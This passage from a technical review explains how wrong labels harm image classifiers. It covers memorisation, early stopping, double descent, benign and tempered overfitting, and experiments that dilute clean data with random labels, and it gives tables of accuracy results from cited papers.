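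The false symmetric labels must have caused most of the collapse, rather than the shortage of correct ones. At a noise rate of 50%, the symmetric and web versions both have only about 21 correctly labelled pictures per class, or about 4,000 in total. The network still reached 70.6% accuracy with the web version, so that many correct labels are enough to learn a good deal about cars.

The noise rate at which accuracy collapses also depends on ordinary training choices. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised peak accuracy from 40.4% to 59.0% at a noise rate of 40%, and from 14.6% to 34.7% at 50%. Accuracy therefore collapsed at a noise rate about ten percentage points higher than it did without dropout. With clean labels, dropout added only 1.9 points to peak accuracy.

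### Baselines from 2025 and 2026

Papers on noise-robust training usually include standard training for comparison, and in these comparisons its accuracy still falls badly under symmetric noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports averages over three runs for an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, both trained from scratch.

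Two other papers used networks pretrained on ImageNet. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T for 40 passes, until the networks had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. ConvNeXt-T is a modern version of the older convolutional network. In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used the larger transformer ViT-B and adjusted only its last two layers, for at most ten passes. They call this linear probing, though the term usually means adjusting only the last layer.

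| Dataset and network (symmetric noise) | Clean | η = 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight-layer, from scratch | 90.4% | 74.8% | 58.1% | 38.8% | 19.2% | *Robust Losses* |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, from scratch | 71.4% | 57.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% | 7.8% | *Robust Losses* |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S, fine-tuned | 98.4% | 90.6% | – | 48.1% | – | Li and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-T, fine-tuned | 98.6% | 92.4% | – | 52.4% | – | Li and colleagues |
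| CIFAR-100, ViT-S, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 84.8% | – | 54.1% | – | Li and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-T, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 85.1% | – | 55.1% | – | Li and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B, last two layers | 80.9% | 78.7% | 76.8% | 73.6% | 66.6% | Moturu and colleagues |

Again, the networks trained from scratch followed the proportional formula fairly closely. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives accuracies of 72, 54, 36 and 18%, slightly below the measured values. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 matched the formula at a noise rate of 20% but then fell below it, reaching 7.8% at a rate of 80%, where the formula gives 14%.

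Baseline accuracies for the same dataset and noise rate can differ widely. Pickler and colleagues report 81.8% for a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, although the eight-layer network scored only 58.1% at the lower rate of 40%. The higher figure is probably close to the peak accuracy during training and the lower one is probably the final accuracy, since a small difference in network design could hardly account for the gap.

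Differences in regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, can also affect reported accuracy. Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025), in *Drainage*, also trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, but with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the parameters to the loss. With 40% class-dependent noise, it scored 82.5%, compared with 73.6% in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*. For each of three noise-robust methods, the two papers' scores were within a percentage point, so the penalty probably explains most of the difference. On CIFAR-100, where the penalty was ten times weaker, the cross-entropy baselines were almost identical, at 41.6% and 41.8%.

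On CIFAR-10, class-dependent noise looks milder than symmetric noise mainly because of how researchers state the rate. The standard recipe changes labels only in a few classes that resemble another class, as trucks resemble automobiles. When Li and colleagues applied it at a nominal 40%, only 20.1% of the labels were wrong. The 73.6% above should therefore be compared with the 74.8% for 20% symmetric noise, not the 58.1% for 40%. On CIFAR-100, where the recipe affects every class, class-dependent and symmetric noise at 40% gave accuracies of 41.8% and 40.0%. Artificial instance-dependent noise at the same rate gave 41.9% on CIFAR-100 and 57.9% on CIFAR-10. In these baselines, the true noise rate mattered far more than the kind of artificial error. Human errors at about 40% did somewhat less harm, leaving accuracies of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 49.7% on CIFAR-100.

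### What pretraining changes

Pretraining usually raises accuracy at every noise rate and slows its decline at low rates. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, the fine-tuned ViT-S lost 7.8 points and the eight-layer network trained from scratch lost 15.6. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned seven network designs and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the noisy datasets. With web noise, the correlation was 0.91 for Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 for Stanford Cars, but it disappeared when the networks were trained from scratch. Pretrained networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to do better with clean labels, so the correlation doesn't prove that they lose less accuracy when labels are wrong.

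Pretraining doesn't stop a network from memorising wrong labels. With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the pretrained ViT-S ended at 48.1% accuracy, only 9 points above the small network trained from scratch. After two passes through the training data, its predictions differed from 61.0% of the labels in a sample where 58.4% were wrong, which suggests that it was classifying roughly nine in ten images correctly. Most of the benefit of pretraining was therefore lost during the other 38 passes.

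Adjusting only the last layers avoids much of this loss, because they have too few parameters to memorise many individual pictures. ViT-B lost just 4 points on CIFAR-100 at a noise rate of 40% and 14 points at 80%, and it still scored 53.0% with 90% of the labels wrong. When Moturu and colleagues trained it on only the correctly labelled half of a set with 50% noise, it scored 74.3%, against 75.2% on the full set. Including the mislabelled pictures therefore did not reduce this network's accuracy, though it did reduce its top-5 accuracy, from 94.9% to 92.6%.

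The same researchers also fine-tuned the whole of ViT-B. At a noise rate of 50%, full fine-tuning averaged 46.3% accuracy and varied widely from run to run, while adjusting only the last two layers averaged 74.7%. The gap exaggerates the advantage of adjusting two layers, because their full fine-tuning scored only 74.9% even with clean labels, whereas the smaller ViT-S reached 90.8% in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

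Adjusting all the layers of a well-tuned network improves accuracy a lot when most labels are right. With 20% noise, the fully fine-tuned ViT-S scored 84.8% on CIFAR-100, higher than ViT-B scored with clean labels when only its last layers could change. At 60% noise, ViT-S scored lower than ViT-B, at 54.1% against 73.6%. Linear interpolation suggests the two would be equally accurate at about 30% noise, but this estimate is rough because the networks and the length of training differed. Stopping the full fine-tuning earlier would raise that noise rate.

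### The number and fineness of the classes

Taha and colleagues suggest that noise harms standard training more as the number of boundaries between classes grows, because accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. But they used different networks and penalties for the two datasets. Li and colleagues used the same networks for both and found the opposite. At 60% symmetric noise, ViT-S lost 50 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 37 on CIFAR-100, and ConvNeXt-T lost 46 and 36. Having more classes can help with this kind of noise because the wrong labels are divided among more of them. At a rate of 60%, each wrong class receives 6.7% of a class's pictures when there are ten classes, and only 0.6% when there are a hundred.

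Fine-grained classes seem to make a network more vulnerable to wrong labels. With 20% symmetric noise, the fine-tuned network's peak accuracy fell by 1.6 points on Mini-ImageNet and by 9.9 on Stanford Cars. However, Stanford Cars also has far fewer pictures per class, and its classes were less well covered by the network's pretraining data. None of these experiments varied only how fine-grained the classes were, so the effect of that factor alone remains uncertain.

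Results for medical images vary just as much from task to task. Moturu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on ten medical datasets with symmetric noise and stopped training early. At a noise rate of 20%, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 7.4 points. At 50%, the median loss was about 9 points, but a classifier of colon tissue lost only 2.6 points (from 95.5% to 92.9%), while a classifier of kidney cells lost 36.9 (from 68.7% to 31.8%). The kidney-cell classifier's accuracy fell most sharply between noise rates of 20% and 30%.

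The stated rates of wrong labels are probably too high for some of these datasets. On the chest X-ray set, which has only two classes, the network still scored 84.2% at a stated rate of 50%. The random replacement labels must sometimes have matched the true ones, so the actual rate was probably about 25%.

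## Why do wrong labels make a classifier worse?

Wrong labels reduce accuracy mainly because a network that trains for long enough memorises them, and then misclassifies new pictures that resemble the mislabelled ones. The network first learns patterns that most pictures of a class share, and scattered errors do little harm at that stage because they largely cancel out. It memorises the wrong labels later, which is why its final accuracy is often below its peak. Under some conditions a network can memorise every wrong label and lose almost no accuracy, but the steep falls in final accuracy described above show that this is not the usual outcome.

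### From shared patterns to single pictures

Suppose a training set has ten classes and 40% symmetric noise. Then 60% of the dog pictures have the label "dog", and about 4.4% have each of the nine wrong labels. In standard training, each picture pushes the network's score for a class by the label (1 for the named class, 0 for the rest) minus the probability the network currently gives that class. At the start, the network gives every class a probability of about 10%. A dog picture labelled "dog" therefore pushes the dog score up by about 0.9 and every other score down by about 0.1. A dog picture labelled "truck" pushes the truck score up by about 0.9 and the dog score down by about 0.1.

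The average push over all the dog pictures is +0.5 on the dog score and −0.056 on each of the others. With clean labels it would be +0.9 and −0.1. The noise cuts the push to 56% of its strength without changing its direction. In general, symmetric noise multiplies the initial push by 1 − ηK/(K − 1), where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong and K is the number of classes.

The average matters because the network can most quickly learn features that many pictures share, such as fur and snouts. Nearly every dog picture affects how the network learns these features, so the effects of the correct labels add up, while those of the wrong labels are spread across nine other classes and mostly offset each other. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains early training the same way. The errors offset each other only if they are scattered. If annotators label every blurred,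 head-on truck "automobile", the errors are consistent, and the network can learn the mistake as easily as a correct pattern.

A network that uses only features common to all dogs minimizes its loss by giving "dog" a probability of 60% and each other class 4.4%, which matches how often the labels occur. It then classifies every dog picture correctly, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. But the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.5, for a correctly labelled picture and −ln 0.044, or 3.1, for a mislabelled one, so the mislabelled pictures account for 80% of the total loss. The network can reduce the total further only by using details that distinguish individual pictures.

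*Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) mapped which parts of an image most affected a network's output. For mislabelled images that the network had memorised, the output depended on areas that might support the wrong label rather than those that would identify the true class. The paper also tested how useful the network's internal features were for a new task, at four depths. Memorisation had damaged only the deepest features, except at 80% symmetric noise, where all four sets were worse.

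### Copying one neighbour or asking eleven

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which doesn't use a neural network, shows why memorising wrong labels reduces accuracy. It stores the labelled training images and classifies a new image by looking up the most similar ones. If all the training images close to the new one truly belong to its class, and each has a wrong label with probability η, independently of the others, then a classifier that copies the label of the single closest image is right with probability 1 − η, or 70% of the time when η is 30%.

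Now suppose there are two classes and the classifier takes a majority vote of the 11 closest images. It is right whenever at least six of the 11 labels are right, which has the probability

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · 0.7<sup>k</sup> · 0.3<sup>11−k</sup> ≈ 0.92,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels from 11. The labels are the same, but the error rate has fallen from 30% to 8%.

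| Noise rate η | Copying the closest label | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real votes are less accurate than this because a wider search brings in pictures of other classes. A vote among 101 pictures only works if the training set has about that many similar pictures of the right class, which is one reason more data can make up for noisy labels.

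A network that has memorised its training set behaves much like the classifier that copies the label of the closest training image. That classifier also reproduces every training label, right or wrong, because each training image is its own closest match. Its accuracy on new pictures is about 1 − η times what it would be with clean labels, and many networks trained from scratch roughly followed this proportional formula. A network near its peak accuracy behaves more like the classifier that takes a vote, because its predictions depend on patterns averaged over many pictures.

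*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) examined what networks predict for inputs close to each training image. Large networks confidently predicted the wrong label throughout the area around a mislabelled image, so they would also mislabel a new image that fell there. Small networks fitted mostly the correctly labelled images and reproduced almost none of the wrong labels.

### The experiments that established memorisation

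Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, which had no connection with the pictures, and trained several standard networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings as with the original labels and in only a little more time, although the researchers had expected training to fail or slow down badly.

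| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

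On ImageNet, the larger Inception v3 network fitted 95.2% of nearly 1.3 million random labels but scored 0.11% on the test set, where guessing would score 0.1%. Dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) are supposed to discourage this kind of fitting, but the network still fitted 91.2% of the labels with both switched on.

The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For their version of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, that is about 102,000 parameters, and their networks had at least ten times as many.

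The networks again fitted all the labels when only some were random, and test error rose steadily to 90%, the error rate of guessing, as the share of random labels increased. The networks had therefore learned what they could from the correct labels while memorising the random ones. A perfect training score thus does not show that the labels are good. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that training error was low with both real and random labels, and only test error differed.

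Networks that can memorise random labels may still learn patterns from real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared learning from real data with learning from noise in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, they trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With real data, the network got some images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, while error rates varied much less between images with random data. Real images evidently contain patterns that make some of them easy, which would make no difference if the network simply stored each one.

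One experiment replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels. As it fitted the rest, accuracy fell and the boundaries between classes became more complex. Both peak and final accuracy were lower in the sets with more random labels, so stopping training at the peak avoids only part of the harm.

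Arpit and colleagues also compared ways to slow memorisation. Dropout worked best because it made random labels much harder to fit while hardly affecting accuracy on real data. This agrees with the results on Stanford Cars, where dropout added far more accuracy with noisy labels than with clean ones.

### Early learning in the simplest case

Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a linear classifier, which adds up its inputs with different weights, goes through the same two stages as the deep networks in these experiments. Their examples come from two round clouds of points in p dimensions, centred at +v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1. Each cloud has a spread of σ in every direction. The best classifier uses only a point's position along v. They then replace a randomly chosen share of the labels with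 coin flips, about half of which are wrong.

If the classifier starts with all its weights at zero, it gives both classes a probability of one half, and every example pushes equally hard. Each correct label pushes the weights towards v and each wrong one pushes them away. With n examples, the average push is

½(1 − 2η) · v + a random part of length about ½σ√(p/n).

At a noise rate of 30%, the first part has length 0.2. If σ is 0.1 and there are fewer dimensions than examples, the random part is shorter than 0.05. The first step is therefore close to the right direction, even though the mislabelled examples push it the wrong way. The classifier gets better at predicting the true class, even for the mislabelled examples.

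As the classifier improves, the correctly labelled examples push less, because it already predicts their labels, and the mislabelled ones push more. The total push then turns away from v towards directions that separate individual examples. The theorem assumes that the clouds are tight enough for the given noise rate and that there are more dimensions than correctly labelled examples, which leaves enough of these directions for the classifier to eventually fit every label. The proof shows that a peak in accuracy followed by memorisation does not require a deep network or any special network design, although real images are not two round clouds.

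Liu and colleagues used this result to design a training method called early-learning regularisation. It keeps a running average t of the network's past predictions for each image and adds λ · log(1 − p·t) to the image's loss, where p is the network's current prediction, p·t measures how closely p and t agree, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term decreases as agreement increases, so training favours keeping the network's early predictions. For mislabelled images, this offsets the push towards the wrong label, and for correctly labelled images, it maintains a push towards the right label that would otherwise fade.

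With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, a different training method raised a ResNet-34's accuracy from 48.2% to 68.3%. The images, labels and network were the same in both cases, so most of the 20-point difference must come from how the wrong labels affected training, not from a shortage of correct ones.

### When a network can only just fit its data

Memorising wrong labels does the most harm when a network is barely able to do so. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% symmetric label noise, for 4,000 passes through the data. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak, then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak came at about the smallest width that could fit nearly all the training labels.

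Label noise makes the peak in test error higher. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error levelled off around that width, and adding noise produced a peak there. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) found that the peak grew and moved to larger networks as noise rose from 0 to 10% and then 20%, since wrong labels take more capacity to fit. A peak can also appear without added noise, as it did on CIFAR-100 with the original labels.

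Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak informally. When a network is only just large enough, effectively one setting of its parameters fits every label, and fitting the wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A much larger network has many settings that fit, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with less distortion. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that training finds such settings partly because the volume of flat solutions, which change little when the parameters change slightly, grows with the size of the network. A blog post by a member of the 2019 team, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), illustrates the idea with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every noisy point and still follows the true curve quite closely.

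Longer training, like larger size, can bring a network to the peak. The 2019 paper defines effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a given network and training procedure can fit with almost no error, and places the peak where this number is about equal to the size of the training set. Longer training raises this number, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run. With 10% noise, the test error of some networks fell, rose and then fell below its first minimum, so stopping when the error first rose would have left those networks less accurate.

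More training data can also move a network to the peak, so adding data can sometimes hurt. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows the same effect in a simpler method. In a regression with 100 adjustable numbers, random errors in the training values add to the test error. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, the amount they add is proportional to n/(100 − n) when there are n < 100 examples, and to 100/(n − 100) when there are more than 100. This part of the error is nine times larger with 90 examples than with 50, because the formula gives 1 for 50 examples and 9 for 90. It gives 10 for 110 examples, 1 again for 200, and 0.1 for 1,000.

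The effect is milder for image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues found a range of sizes at which a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 gained nothing from four times as many images, with or without 20% label noise. Their clearest case of more data making a network worse was a translation network trained on 4.5 times as many sentences. Smaller and larger networks benefited from the extra data. In their experiments, more data never hurt when training stopped at the best moment.

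*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cites the effect of early stopping as a reason to think double descent matters little in practice. That seems right for anyone who uses clean validation images to decide when to stop training. But someone who trains a medium-sized network on noisy labels without stopping early could still run into the peak in test error, and would find that newly collected images helped less than expected.

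### Can memorisation be harmless?

Past the peak, larger networks memorise every wrong label but make fewer mistakes on new images. In the ideal case, which researchers call benign overfitting, a classifier fits all its noisy labels and still predicts almost as well as possible. The argument is that two random directions in a very high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a classifier can fit each wrong label by adjusting in a direction that hardly any other image shares. In nearest-neighbour terms, the area around a mislabelled image where the wrong label applies becomes so small that new images almost never fall inside it.

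Mathematicians have proved that a classifier can fit wrong labels and still classify new examples well, but under demanding conditions. A theorem in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) requires a separation between the two classes that grows without limit as the noise rate approaches 50%, and a large amount of input variation unrelated to the class. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all such results for neural networks need many more dimensions than examples. Image datasets usually have more examples than dimensions. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

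A more common outcome is "tempered" overfitting, in which memorisation leaves a lasting error that grows with the noise rate but stays well below the error of random guessing. Copying the label of the closest training image, for example, leaves a lasting error of about η. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives such an error floor for networks that fit corrupted training values exactly, and cites earlier experiments in which such a floor was typical. The final accuracies of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet also fit tempered overfitting much better than benign overfitting.

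*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) challenges the usual advice about early stopping. The researchers trained networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, and added 1,400 pictures of automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. As expected, shallow networks became worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and kept it for the rest of the 1,500 training passes. The result held for other loss functions and training recipes. The researchers hypothesise that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even with extensive label noise.

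This hypothesis looks too broad. The test set contained no automobiles, so the memorised labels applied to a kind of picture the network was never tested on. In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers gave random labels to 1,400 of the cats and dogs. About half of those labels were right by chance, so the noise rate was only 10%. The deeper networks still lost little accuracy late in training, although some trained with one of the two recipes finished visibly below their best accuracy.

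Other large networks have lost much more accuracy. The network that Jiang and colleagues trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet had about 900 parameters per training picture, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová count 100 per picture as large. With 10% symmetric noise, its final accuracy was 5 points below its peak, and with 40% it was 13 points below. The number of classes may explain part of the difference, since Mini-ImageNet has a hundred and the cats and dogs dataset has only two, but nobody seems to have tested this.

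Wrong labels can also do harm even when the curve is flat at the end of training. In the cat and dog experiments, the curve levelled off at accuracies that varied substantially with the share of random labels, which went as high as 80%. Some of that variation must come from having fewer correctly labelled pictures, because the researchers kept the total number fixed.

The same paper offers a theory of when early stopping helps. It concerns kernel methods, which classify a new example by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The similarity measure has one part that lets the method learn a simple rule shared by all the examples, with strength μ₁, and another that lets it adjust its answer for each training example separately, with strength μ★. If a fraction ε of the labels are coin flips, so that η = ε/2, stopping early improves accuracy only when

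μ₁/μ★ > [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]<sup>−1/2</sup>.

The threshold on the right-hand side is 0.83 at a noise rate of 10% and 0.34 at 30%, so a method with a ratio of 0.5 should train to the end at 10% noise and stop early at 30%. When the ratio is above the threshold, the method has too little room for separate adjustments and fits the wrong labels partly by distorting the shared rule. When the ratio is below the threshold, accuracy keeps improving until every label fits, but the shared rule is weaker than it could be. A method exactly at the threshold beats every other method in the family, no matter when the others stop training. The gains can be small; in one worked case, stopping at the best moment improved accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

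The theory proves that, at least for this family of methods, a classifier can memorise many wrong labels and still reach the best possible accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová acknowledge that it doesn't explain why deep networks sometimes do the same. They also cite two 2025 analyses of shallow networks that do learn their own features, both of which found that fitting the noisy labels eventually reduces accuracy.

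Some of the harm from late training differs from one network to another, and averaging the networks' outputs can reduce it. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained language models repeatedly on the same text. Performance on new text was best after about 9 to 14 passes and then declined, but averaging the outputs of several separately trained models reduced the decline and moved the best stopping point later. In their theory, which covers a simplified kind of network, averaging reduces the error that differs between models but not the error they share because they learned from the same data. Nakkiran and colleagues had likewise found that averaging several image classifiers helped most near the double-descent peak. But when networks trained on the same wrong labels have all memorised the same mistake, averaging their answers will not correct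 it, however many networks there are.

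## Can a classifier learn when most of its labels are wrong?

A classifier can learn even when most of its labels are wrong, provided that the errors are scattered and enough correct labels remain. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on 100 random labels for every correct one, and the best network still recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Most of the experiments above, which found steep losses in accuracy, overwrote correct labels, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept them all. They also gave each image many conflicting labels, which makes any single wrong label harder to memorise.

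### Diluting a clean training set

For each dilution ratio α (the number of random labels added per clean one), the researchers trained networks at several learning rates (the size of the training steps) and reported the best result.

| Dataset | Dilution ratio α | Noise rate η | Accuracy | Typical accuracy with clean labels | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 91% | about 99% | 10% |
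| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% | about 95% | 10% |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 5 | 83% | 70% | about 90% | 0.5% |

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* plots its noise-free results as curves without giving exact figures, so the clean accuracies in the table are typical values for similar networks. Compared with these values, the noise roughly tripled the number of mistakes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and multiplied it by about nine on MNIST. The paper's title is therefore fair only in that the networks still learned most of the task. Choosing the best learning rate for each noise level also makes the results look somewhat better, as does reporting peak accuracy.

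Larger networks tolerated wrong labels better. On MNIST with α = 100, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, scored only 40%, while a network with four convolutional layers scored 91%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a 101-layer ResNet fell more slowly than that of networks with four or six convolutional layers. Larger networks can memorise more, but the extra capacity was of little use for memorising in this design because no network can fit 101 conflicting labels for the same picture.

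### The critical amount of clean data

Rolnick and colleagues varied the number of clean MNIST labels at several ratios of noisy to clean labels (α) to see how much clean data a network needs. Accuracy rose steeply up to a critical number of clean labels and then levelled off. The networks needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. With enough clean labels, they reached similar accuracies at different noise levels.

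These two figures are exactly proportional to α, but the researchers describe the requirement as growing slightly faster. The total number of labels grows much faster, from 22,000 at α = 10 to 510,000 at α = 50, or 23 times as many for five times the dilution. The researchers did not try ratios far above 100 because the network might have needed more than MNIST's 60,000 clean labels.

A newer experiment also suggests that large datasets tolerate more noise. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained for longer as they added wrong labels, so that each network saw the same number of correctly labelled examples. They trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and the transformer ViT-B on ImageNet, all from scratch. The last column shows results with the length of training fixed instead.

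| Wrong labels per correct one | η | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes | All of ImageNet | All of ImageNet, fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95.3% | 79.0% | 64.5% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 95.1% | 77.3% | 63.4% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 90.2% | 67.7% | 57.6% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 89.2% | 63.7% | 57.2% | 73.7% | 71.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 85.4% | 61.7% | 45.9% | 74.8% | 71.1% |

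With half the labels wrong, accuracy fell by almost 19 points on 100 ImageNet classes but by less than 3 on the full dataset, even with the length of training held fixed. Peng and Jin acknowledge that the slight gain in the previous column comes from training for twice as long. They attribute the smaller drop on the full dataset to its 1.28 million correctly labelled pictures. But the full dataset also has 1,000 classes instead of 100, which spreads the wrong labels more thinly, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

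### Why random errors cancel

Rolnick and colleagues attribute their results to random errors largely cancelling each other out. The same thing happened in the dog example in the previous section, where symmetric noise weakened the average push on the network without changing its direction. Each example in a batch contributes a gradient, the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce its loss. In a diluted set, the average gradient at the start of training keeps 1/(1 + α) of its strength.

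A single batch gives only a rough estimate of that average. The researchers used batches of 128 in most experiments. At α = 10, such a batch holds about 12 examples from the clean set and 116 with random labels. At α = 100, it holds one or two from the clean set. In a batch of B examples, the useful part of the gradient grows in proportion to B/(1 + α), while the leftover from random labels that fail to cancel grows roughly as √B. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore proportional to

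√B / (1 + α).

To keep this ratio constant while α rises from 10 to 100, the batch would have to be about 84 times as large. This is what Rolnick and colleagues mean when they say that noisy labels reduce the effective batch size.

They tested the idea by training a small convolutional network on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256 examples. Larger batches made the network more tolerant of noise. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by training on clean labels with a "noisy loss function". For a picture to which the network gives probability p<sub>k</sub> for class k, the loss is

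H<sub>α</sub> = −(1/(1 + α)) · log p<sub>true</sub> − (α/(1 + α)) · (1/K) · Σ<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>,

where K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy for the true label, and the second is the average loss from random labels. The second term is smallest when every class has the same probability, so it makes the network less confident but favours no wrong class. At α = 10 with ten classes, the loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of 18.2% and each other class 9.1%. The network is then very unsure of every picture and still right about all of them. In the experiment, accuracy did not fall as α increased.

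That result supports the claim that random labels do no harm on average. But it does not show that large batches alone remove the harm, because the simulated loss gives every picture each wrong label in exactly equal proportion. A real training set has a limited number of labels, and their accidental patterns remain however large the batches are.

Lower learning rates also help, because smaller steps let the errors of successive batches offset each other. A four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 trained best on clean labels at a learning rate of 1, but training at that rate became unstable with noisy labels.

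Peng and Jin measured the cancellation directly, though in the language model GPT-2 rather than an image classifier. Before training, gradients from clean examples pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Gradients from corrupted examples had an average similarity very close to zero, both to each other and to the clean ones. With half the data corrupted, doubling the batch from four examples to eight increased the combined clean gradient by 88% and the combined corrupted gradient by 45%. The increase would be 100% if the gradients agreed perfectly and 41% if their directions were random.

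The same arithmetic roughly predicts the critical amount of clean data. If B is the whole training set, the total number of labels must grow as (1 + α)², and the number of clean labels as 1 + α. Given 2,000 clean labels at α = 10, this predicts about 9,300 at α = 50, close to the 10,000 required in the MNIST experiment. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives a formula for two classes that implies the same growth, with D noisy labels equivalent to D(1 − 2η)² clean ones.

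### Biased errors and irrelevant pictures

Cancellation should work less well when the errors favour one class. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with α = 20, where evenly spread noise gives a picture its true label 14.3% of the time and each wrong label 9.5%. They then made some wrong labels more common than others. A parameter δ set the bias, from 0 for evenly spread errors to 1 when the most common wrong label was as frequent as the true one. In different runs, the bias favoured the digits a network most easily confused with the true one, those it least often confused with it, or digits in random order.

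Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread noise until δ was nearly 1. The true label had to be only slightly more common than the most common wrong one, by perhaps a percentage point. It made little difference which digits the bias favoured, although a random order reduced accuracy slightly more than favouring easily confused digits.

Peng and Jin found a similar sharp drop in accuracy when they gave all the mislabelled images in each class the same wrong label. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.0%, close to the 89.2% with evenly spread errors. With half of them wrong, it was 40.7%, compared with 85.4% when the errors were evenly spread. The right label and the wrong one are then equally common in each class, so the labels don't indicate which is right.

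Rolnick and colleagues also diluted CIFAR-10 with pictures from outside the dataset. When these pictures came from CIFAR-100 and had random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Because the labels were random, the loss cannot have been smaller because the wrong pictures resembled the right ones. In this experiment, being outside the class list must have been enough to make a wrong picture less harmful. This helps to explain why web noise is often milder than symmetric noise.

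Accuracy did not fall at any dilution ratio tested when the extra images were white noise (random speckle with the same average brightness and variation as real CIFAR-10 images). A network can easily tell speckle from photographs, so what it learns about speckle need not affect its answers on photographs.

### The objection about reused pictures

Repeating the same pictures could make the task easier than it appears. At α = 100, a picture carries its true label 11 times on average and each wrong label 10 times. In principle, a network could then learn each picture's most common label, which would give it the right answer for every training image despite the noise.

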